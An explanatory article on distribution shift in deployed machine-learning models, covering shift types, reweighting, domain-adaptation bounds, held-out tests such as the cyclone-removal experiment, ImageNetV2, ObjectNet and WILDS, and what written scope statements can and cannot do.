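# Distribution shift, out-of-distribution testing and documented scope in deployed machine-learning systems

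## What distribution shift is, and what a written scope is meant to do about it

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as a rule for labelling new scans fitted to thousands of earlier scans and their diagnoses. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is used on later. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of case occurs. A hospital in a retirement town and a hospital beside a university scan different mixtures of people, so a model's accuracy may differ between them even if they use the same make of scanner.

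Routine testing misses this difference. According to a 2021 Stanford AI Lab post on the problem, one of the most common assumptions in machine learning is that training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution. In practice, a developer collects a dataset, splits it at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. The random split makes the assumption true, but the resulting score only measures performance on that dataset, so a hospital that contributed no data to it can learn little from the score.

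In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs from it in some stated way, such as another hospital or another decade. Write p for the training distribution and q for the distribution in deployment. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the error in deployment into two parts:

error under q = error under p + price of moving from p to q

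A larger sample from the old source gives a better estimate of the error under the original distribution p, but it does not reduce the extra error under the deployment distribution q. Developers can try to reduce that extra error by building a more robust model. They can also leave the model unchanged and narrow q by documenting where people should and should not use it. This document is called a scope statement.

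### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between an input x and its correct answer y stays the same.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency or kind, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. A road camera records more darkness in December than in June, and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- Label shift: the outcomes change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. The example in Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, is a disease that is commoner at one hospital than at another and causes the same symptoms at both.
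- Concept shift: the correct answer for the same input changes. A newsletter that one person reads every week is spam to the next person.

Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, simulate a model that estimates a tumour's size from a scan, where the signal is the sum of the tumour's volume, the dose of contrast agent and some noise. If researchers discard scans because of how the scans look, they get a covariate shift, and the learned relation between scan and tumour still holds. If patients with a low dose tend to drop out of the dataset, the relation changes. The remaining patients had high doses, so a given signal corresponds to a smaller tumour among them than in the full population, and a model trained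 on them will underestimate tumour size. Researchers need to know why scans are missing to tell the harmless case from the harmful one.

### Two calculations

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on daytime images and 70% accurate on night images. On a test set with nine daytime images for every night image, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If a customer then installs it where 60% of the images are taken at night, its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The error rate rises from 7.5% to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. This is a mild case of pure covariate shift, because both kinds of image were in the training data and only their proportions changed. A customer can calculate the accuracy for any mixture of day and night images from the two separate figures, but not from the 92.5% alone.

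Label shift can make a test's alarms less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 0.80 (it flags 80% of the people who have the disease) and a specificity of 0.90 (it clears 90% of those who don't). If 10% of patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients the test correctly flags 80 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is 80/170, or about 47%. If only 2% have the disease, the test flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and its PPV falls to 16/114, or about 14%.

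AUROC, the most widely quoted summary score, does not reflect this. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the definition draws one case from each group, the relative size of the groups does not affect the score. For this test, AUROC is 0.85 at both clinics, counting ties as half.

Dockès and colleagues point out that if the clinic knows its own prevalence, it can correct the model's probabilities for label shift with Bayes' rule, without retraining. This changes a predicted probability of 47% to a more accurate 14%, but it removes none of the 98 false alarms. To reduce those, the clinic has to raise the alarm threshold and accept that it will miss more sick patients.

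### Reweighting, and where it stops working

Covariate shift also has a general-purpose correction called importance weighting, which Liu and Guo credit to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Each training example gets the weight q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. Since p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), the weighted training set has, on average, the same composition as the deployment data. In the camera example, a night image gets the weight 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a daytime image gets 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Applying the same weights to the test set corrects the 92.5% to 80%.

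Reweighting can give a few examples most of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 images with these weights are equivalent to about 265 unweighted ones. If only one training image in a thousand came at night, its weight would be 600, and the 1,000 images would be equivalent to about three. Reweighting can also do harm where it isn't needed. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smokes, and tested them on people of a different age range. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but made a flexible one worse, presumably because the flexible model had already learned a rule that held for both age ranges, so reweighting only added noise.

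Where p(x) = 0, computing the weight means dividing by zero, and no amount of data helps. If a heart-failure dataset contains only men, as in an example from the same paper, reweighting the men cannot add women to it. The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives a probability above zero, and a model has to extrapolate outside the support of its training distribution. Because reweighting cannot supply the missing cases, *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) treats a change of support as a separate level of difficulty from a change of frequencies.

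Zhao gives a short proof that extrapolation comes with no guarantee. Suppose a model learns to answer a yes-or-no question about images from training data that contain no night images. Imagine two worlds where the correct answers are the same for every daytime image and opposite for every night image. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the trained model is too, and it gets each night image wrong in exactly one of them. Its error rates on night images in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%. If 60% of the test images are night images, the model's overall error rate is at least 30% in one of the worlds.

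A classifier trained on pedestrians at noon may still work at night, because pedestrians have much in common at both times and real conditions aren't chosen to make it fail. How well it works depends on the assumptions its designers built in. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed whole regions from 40 data tables, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing regions. A model made of smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method built from decision trees. Smoothness was a good assumption for those tables, but training data can't show whether it holds in regions the data doesn't cover.

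### What a guarantee would need

The best-known attempt to say what would have to be true comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that a company trains on the mail of its current users (the source) and gives to a new user (the target). For any classifier h from the class of rules under consideration, and leaving out an allowance for finite samples,

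target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is the part that routine testing measures. The divergence compares the two sets of inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree with each other on some fraction of source mail and some fraction of target mail, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of rules. Estimating it doesn't require labels for the new user's mail. In practice, researchers approximate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does badly, the divergence is small.

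Concept shift enters the bound through the last term, λ, which is the source error plus the target error of the best single rule for both. If the new user marks as spam what the old users wanted to read, no single rule works well for everyone, and λ is large.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence, and on the source they can only disagree where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target. With a source error of 3%, half the divergence at 10% and λ at 4%, the error for the new user is at most 17%.

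Computing λ takes labelled mail from the new user, which the company lacks, so someone has to assume that it is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that, when labels from the target are missing, covariate shift combined with only a small λ or only a small divergence is not enough. In each case, there are problems on which the learner's error exceeds one half with probability above one half. Ben-David and colleagues state that their bound is relative to the best joint rule, and that an absolute bound would require a specific assumption about how source and target relate.

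For a large neural network, the bound is usually too loose to be useful numerically. It is useful for identifying the assumptions a person has to accept before trusting an old test score in a new setting. A developer can check some of these assumptions beforehand with unlabelled data. The rest require labelled cases from the new setting or an argument that they hold there.

### The missing cyclones

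It is hard to tell from ordinary failures how real models behave outside their training support, because a model may do badly on a rare event for several reasons. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by deliberately creating a gap in the training data.

They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further. Its training data are a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. The team removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed about a quarter of the data and roughly every Category 3 to 5 cyclone. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing other samples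 at random and keeping all the strong storms. They trained the model on each set five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 of roughly Category 5, the top of the scale.

The pattern appeared in forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, when its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The models trained on strong storms forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts brought the pressure below the Category 5 threshold of 970 hPa. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening from the outset and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. These models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated the error. The result was the same across all 20 storms. The control, trained with randomly chosen data removed, did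 about as well as the full model, so the smaller quantity of data was not the cause.

The models trained on the reduced data did about as well on the standard global weather scores as those trained on the full data, and they tracked the storms' paths about as well. An evaluator with only those figures would have had no reason to worry. The reduced data still included plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, from storms in the middle latitudes. These didn't help, apparently because those storms involve different physics and a different relationship between low pressure and high wind.

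The team also removed the strong storms from one ocean basin at a time. One model had no strong storms from the Western Pacific in its training data, and another had none from the North Atlantic. Both forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the missing basin, with many forecasts well below 970. The forecast storms were generally weaker than the full model's, though 3 of the 13 Pacific forecasts were close. Because the model's inputs carry information about location, a violent Atlantic storm was strictly outside the training support of a model that had only Pacific ones, yet that model still forecast strengthening. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data contain something that works the same way, even if it happened elsewhere.

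Sun and colleagues tested one model and one type of extreme, and they expected the result to extend to other models. Later work mostly supports this. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind. Most of them beat the leading European physics-based model on temperature in general, but all of them did worse than it on the records at almost every lead time, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Since the study removed nothing from the training data, it can't separate missing examples from other causes, such as these models' tendency to smooth out peaks. Two AI models forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 well five days ahead, although it was nearly twice the local maximum in the training data. *Predicting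 regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) traces this to heavier storms of the same kind elsewhere in the training data, and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. This study fine-tuned existing models instead of retraining them from scratch, so its evidence is less direct than that of the cyclone experiment.

The newest systems are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 season the best AI model tested placed storms more accurately than the European physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases, but still made peak winds too weak. Storm paths depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that predicts intensity better than the specialised regional models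 after training on a dedicated cyclone database. This approach adds information about cyclones to the training data, but doesn't show that a model can do without that information.

### Building a test that differs on purpose

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is test data chosen to differ from the training data in a stated way. There are six main ways to make one.

- Re-collect: repeat the procedure that produced the original test set, as closely as possible, and gather new items.
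- Corrupt: take existing items and damage them in controlled amounts, with blur, noise or altered colours.
- Hold out a group: keep everything from one hospital, camera, country or period out of training and test on that.
- Hold out an extreme: keep the strong end of some scale out of training, as in the cyclone experiment.
- Cover a list of conditions: write down the circumstances of use and collect test cases for each, including the rare ones.
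- Write new items: have people compose questions or tasks that the training data cannot already contain.

Success on one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others. The Stanford AI Lab cites a method that made models more robust on a standard set of images but consistently less robust on real satellite images. In medicine, the usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a site that took no part in building it. This improves on a random split, but Dockès and colleagues identify a weakness. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere, the external dataset lacks them too, so neither dataset represents the patients on the ward.

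Shift does not always do harm. When assembling its collection of OOD tests, the Stanford group looked at data from driving, policing and computational biology, and left some of it out because accuracy hardly dropped or because the drop had other causes. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often shift does serious harm, though it does show how severe the harm can be.

### The written scope and its three functions

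A scope statement is any document that specifies which users, inputs and conditions a system is meant for, and which it is not. It may be a model card, which is a short standard document that developers publish with a model, or an operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which an automated vehicle is designed to work. Other examples are a medical device's indications for use, a vendor's fact sheet and legally required instructions. In the theory's terms, whoever writes a scope statement makes the assumption that links p and q, and limits q to the cases where that assumption seems defensible.

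People expect three separate things of these documents, and a text that does one of them well may be useless for another.

One purpose of a written scope is to inform users. "Tested on images that were 90% daytime; 70% accurate at night" is enough information for a customer with a night-time site to reject the system. This works if the right person reads the scope before relying on the system. The scope also needs to give figures for each condition, because an overall average would have hidden the low accuracy at night.

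Another purpose of a written scope is to direct testing. If the scope includes night-time use, the system should be tested in night-time conditions, and a reader can compare the claimed conditions with the tested ones to find gaps. The conditions must be specific enough to collect data for, and "suitable for normal lighting" is too vague.

The third is to trigger a stop when conditions leave the scope, so that the system hands over to a person, falls back on something safer or declines to answer. For this purpose, the scope has to refer to something that a person or a machine can measure at the moment of use. For darkness, a clock or a light sensor is enough. Where no simple measurement exists, engineers may add an OOD detector, which judges for each input whether the model is being used outside its training data. Zhao also describes a stricter variant for whole batches, in which a learning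 procedure receives unlabelled data from the new site and must either return a model with low error or reject the site.

Many sensible scope conditions fail this last requirement. "For clinics where about 10% of patients have the disease" is informative and testable, but a clinic can't check it against a single patient. It would have to count confirmed cases over weeks to notice a breach. "Not for storms that reach Category 5" is an accurate limit for the cyclone model trained without strong storms, but a forecaster can't apply it because they don't yet know whether the storm will reach Category 5. Forecasters do know the current pressure, and a rule against using the model below 988 hectopascals would have excluded the forecasts that Sun and colleagues started when a storm was already strong. It would have allowed the ones they started a day before the storm crossed that threshold, which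 began from tropical pressures well represented in the training data and went wrong about a day later. To stop those in time, a forecaster would have needed other evidence, such as a physics-based forecast that showed the storm still deepening.

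## Image classifiers tested on a newly collected ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to train and compare image classifiers. The standard version has 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most papers use the validation images as the test set. Models are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which their first guess is right. The closest thing these classifiers had to a written scope was ImageNet's collection procedure. The images came from photo-sharing and search sites, mainly Flickr. Paid workers kept those that showed the named object and were told to avoid drawings and paintings.

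### Repeating the collection

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same validation images for almost ten years, so the models' scores might have been inflated. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in the same way as the old one (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

1. They gathered candidate images for each class from Flickr, following the original search method and taking only images uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's.
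2. They showed the candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each grid and picked the images that belonged to the class. Some old validation images were mixed in.
3. For each image they computed the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked it. Images with a low frequency are often ambiguous, and classifiers get more of them wrong.
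4. For each class they drew ten candidates whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the old images. If 40% of the old goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, then so did four of the ten new ones.
5. They removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

The result was ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images. Every model did worse on it than on the old images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the best model on the old images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These and the other 2019 scores below are no longer current. The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first to third, the fourth-place model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

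Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point. Overfitting to the old test set doesn't explain it well either. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so their accuracy should have dropped more, but each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount would still be consistent with the data. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder, and they built two further test sets from the same candidate images to see how much the filtering affected accuracy.

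| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images above 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Accuracy varies by 14 points depending on which set is used, more than it varies among all the post-AlexNet models the team tested.

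### Noise in the matching

The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, so the matched set should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching introduced a bias, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is.

They explain it with an analogy to coins. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips. The Flickr candidates were like the fair pile because they included many poor images, some of which got good results from their ten workers by chance. The old ImageNet images had already passed a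 filter years before, so a good result for one of them was more likely to reflect its quality.

In a simplified model of the process with n workers per image, a share n/(n + k) of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. The constant k depends on the shapes of the two distributions and equals 4 in the example that Engstrom and colleagues plot. In that example, the share rises from 71% with ten workers to 91% with forty, but no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

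The team asked 40 workers about each image and found average selection frequencies of 85% for the old images and 81% for the new ones. They then estimated how models would do on new images that were truly as recognisable as the old, and the accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. This estimate depends on a statistical model, because selection frequencies from 40 workers are still noisy. Reweighting the new images by their measured frequencies leaves a gap of 5.7 points, and a standard bias correction leaves 4.6. By all three estimates, selection explains at least half of the drop. Differences between individual workers, which the analysis leaves out, might explain some of the rest.

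Old and new scores remain closely related after the correction, although the slope falls to 1.01 ± 0.09. Later models no longer appear to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, but they don't lose more either, so there is still no sign of the usual kind of overfitting. The correction doesn't change the scores measured on the 10,000 images, only their explanation. A difference of four or five points in how readily people recognise the images lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about eight points. A scope statement such as "Flickr photographs of these 1,000 classes" would have covered both test sets, and a careful team working from the original instructions didn't notice the difference between them.

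### Damaged images and controlled photographs

ImageNetV2 was meant to differ from the original as little as possible. Two other test sets from the same year differ from it deliberately. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by damaging the existing validation images with software. There are 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, a model's score is

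corruption error = its error rates summed over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over the same levels

and the headline figure is the average over the 15 kinds. ResNet-50, a widely used model of the time, scored 77%. On undamaged images it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost part of its lead when the images were damaged. The loss was uneven. With altered brightness its errors were 57% of AlexNet's, and with the blur of frosted glass they were 89%.

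Every image is also available undamaged, so any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. The shift is a covariate shift by construction. The severity levels are useful for writing a scope statement because they show roughly how much blur a model tolerates, and a camera system can measure blur. The headline figure is much less useful because it gives snow and compression equal weight, even for a camera inside a warehouse, and it is a ratio to AlexNet's error rather than an error rate. A deployer needs the raw error for each kind of damage and an estimate of how often each occurs on site, though software-generated fog may still differ from real fog.

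In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs under controlled conditions by having workers photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to place the object. Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, nearly a quarter of which showed screens, and the team kept 50,000. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In a preliminary check, people named about 95% of the objects.

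Each photograph has a record of its conditions, so the team could look for the cause of the drop in accuracy. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. Keeping only the favourable settings brought accuracy most of the way back to ImageNet levels.

Clutter in the photographs also lowered accuracy. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the models had to label whole scenes containing several objects. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of 18,574 photographs and ran six models on the boxed area alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own whole-scene tests, but only about 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. He calculates that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

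A company whose camera always looks straight down could use ObjectNet's top-view photographs and ignore the others. The overall score is harder to apply because random rotation makes strange poses far more common than in a real kitchen. The score is probably too pessimistic for a kitchen and may be about right for a bin of jumbled goods. All the objects are movable household items, so the test provides no evidence about street signs or animals.

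### Accuracy on the line

Scores on these test sets are low, but they can often be predicted from a model's accuracy on ordinary test data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R²) for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or quantity of training data changed both accuracies, but the model stayed on the line.

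The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such lines. Suppose that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a model of skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. Averaging over all the images gives

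probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A model's skill is the same on both test sets and only μ and σ change, so the probit of its accuracy on one set is a linear function of the probit of its accuracy on the other. If the spread of difficulty is also the same, every model loses the same amount on the probit scale. The ImageNetV2 results were close to this. A loss of 0.34 would lower AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 43.0% and PNASNet's from 82.9% to 72.9%, and the measured accuracies were 44.0% and 72.2%. Recht and colleagues offer this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

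The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how much the two accuracies can differ, but allows any difference within that limit. The observed lines relate the two accuracies much more precisely. Where a line holds, the model with the best ordinary score is also the best choice for the new setting, and testing a few older models there is enough to predict how a new one will do. But each shift has its own line, and drawing it requires labelled data from the new setting. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* notes that benchmarks have traditionally been used both to compare methods and to represent the real world. Here, ImageNet worked well for comparing methods but represented the real world poorly.

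The relation also fails for some shifts. On slides of tumour tissue from a hospital left out of training, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to small images, R² fell to 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images. This suggests that a shift disturbs the ranking of models when it changes that pattern.

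*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with nuisance features (parts of the input that are irrelevant to the answer), can be enough to make accuracy on ordinary test data negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would then tend to select one that does worse in deployment. A deployer can't tell from the ordinary score alone which of these cases applies.

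### Models trained on web images and captions

Some models score well above the line, and researchers call this gap effective robustness. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so it needs no training on ImageNet. An early version scored 63.4% on the original ImageNet images. The formula that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 50% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that score, but CLIP reached 56%. Its advantage on sketches was much larger.

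One possible reason is that the web contains plenty of sketches, in which case the "shifted" images were not out-of-distribution for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-copies of the ImageNet-Sketch test images. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contained near-copies of 3.1% of them, and ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. The researchers then took a version of LAION with 201 million images, removed the roughly 8 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50% to 45%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to get about 14%. Close resemblance to the test images therefore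 explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The paper acknowledged a gap in this argument. Removing the sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch leaves the sketches of cats, and a model may learn from those what a sketch looks like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that even after images close to any of six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the training data, or some 12 million images, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The team trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it to build a set of 57 million photographs. CLIP trained on these alone did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

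The two experiments are compatible because CLIP can recognize a sketch of an object without having seen that object sketched before, but much of its success with sketches comes from having seen other sketches. The AI weather models showed a similar pattern with storms from other oceans. The experiments don't establish why CLIP also does well on ObjectNet, where removing the closest matches changed accuracy by less than a point. The stricter experiment would be hard to repeat there because nobody has a clear rule for sorting web images into usual and unusual poses.

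For a buyer, what "robust to sketches" means depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but partly in-distribution for CLIP, and only someone with access to the training data can check. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. If a vendor doesn't describe the training data, a high score on a standard shifted test set is weak evidence of how the model will handle a shift that the web doesn't cover.

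### Predicting accuracy without labels

A deployer usually has many unlabelled images from the new site. Several methods estimate accuracy from these images alone. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold on the model's confidence. If a model is 80% accurate on labelled validation data, the method chooses the threshold so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 80% of those images. If its confidence exceeds the threshold on only 65% of the new images, the predicted accuracy is 65%. Another method runs several models on the new images and measures how often they agree. A third slightly alters each image and checks whether the model's answer changes.

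*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It counted a method as effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

More than half of the methods were effective on only four of the 29 datasets, and two of those four consist of small images damaged by software, which earlier studies of these methods mostly used as tests. The methods differed widely, however. Agreement between models was effective on 20 datasets, with correlations of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.97 on ObjectNet. It failed on images from wildlife cameras in new locations, where no method had a correlation above 0.7. On tumour slides from a new hospital and chest X-rays of an under-served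 group of patients, its correlations were −0.64 and −0.53, so it tended to rank the worse models higher.

Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the worst cases. In a dataset of celebrity faces, most blond people are women, and models learn to use sex to predict hair colour. They then label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence counts these errors as evidence of good performance. More generally, as in Zhao's example of the two worlds, any method that uses only the images depends on an assumption about how images and labels are related at the new site.

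The benchmark's main results also concern rankings, which help someone choosing among many models. A clinic with a single model needs to know whether that model's accuracy is 60% or 90%, which even a perfect ranking doesn't show. Some of the methods estimate accuracy directly, but the clinic would have to label a sample of its own images to check the estimate.

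## Tumour detection tested on a hospital left out of training

The tumour slides that did not fit Miller and colleagues' straight-line pattern come from Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) put together in *WILDS* to test models on shifts that occur in real use. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue, a scanner turns it into a very large image, and the model predicts whether a small square of that image contains tumour.

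The data come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 patches, half of them with tumour in the central region. They trained a standard image network on three of the hospitals, used the fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth. They did this ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things.

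| Patches tested | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the 30 training slides | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital (10 slides) | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital (10 slides) | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

Guessing would score 50%. The error rate at the fifth hospital is more than four times the error rate on the training slides.

### Why the split is by hospital

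A random split would have hidden this. The patches are 96 pixels wide and start every 32 pixels, so neighbours share two thirds of their area. Under a random split, most test patches would overlap with training patches, and all would share a stain and a scanner with thousands of others. The original Camelyon17 competition divided its data more carefully, but still had slides from all five hospitals in both the training and test sets.

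The 93.2% was measured on patches from slides that the model had trained on, so the 23-point gap combines the effects of new slides and a new hospital. The fifth hospital's slides might also just be harder. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the extra slide added only about 5,000 patches to some 300,000. If the slides were just harder, such a small sample of the hospital's data would not have helped so much, so most of the drop looks like a real effect of the shift. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost ten points.

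### Unseen groups and changed proportions

Koh and colleagues call the Camelyon17 problem domain generalization because the test hospital was absent from the training data. The developer therefore has no accuracy figure for that hospital to include in the average. In what they call subpopulation shift, by contrast, every group was in the training data and only the shares change, as with the day and night images.

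Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the per-group accuracies. Accuracy on any mixture of the tested groups is a weighted average of these, so it can't be lower than the worst-group figure. Worst-group accuracy can be far below the overall average. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise toxic online comments, and grouped the comments by which demographic identity they mention and whether they are toxic. The model was 92.2% accurate on average and 56.0% accurate on the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error on whichever group currently has the highest error, raised the 56.0% to 70.0%. Simply balancing the classes did about as well.

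Some cases combine the two problems. In one WILDS dataset, the training set has satellite images from before 2013, and the test set has images of the same regions of the world from 2016 onwards. A model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. A model trained on the earlier images scored 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for one whose training data included images from the later years.

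Performance on the worst group is a minimum only for the groups tested. A model could do much worse at a fourth hospital than at any of the three it was trained on.

### Ten runs of the same recipe

The standard deviation at the fifth hospital is 6.4 points, so two training runs that differ only in their seed will typically differ by about seven points there. Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well everywhere, but they could not reliably identify those runs from the training and validation data.

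D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain this kind of result in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Suppose one model recognises tumour by cell shape and another by a shade of purple. If both work at the training hospitals, the ordinary test can't distinguish them, and an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

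Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that every model would pick up. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs can learn to rely on the ink. Because the ink improves the network's score on the ordinary test, retraining with another seed would produce another model that relies on ink. With underspecification, the training procedure may be able to return a good model, but the developer needs a further test to identify it.

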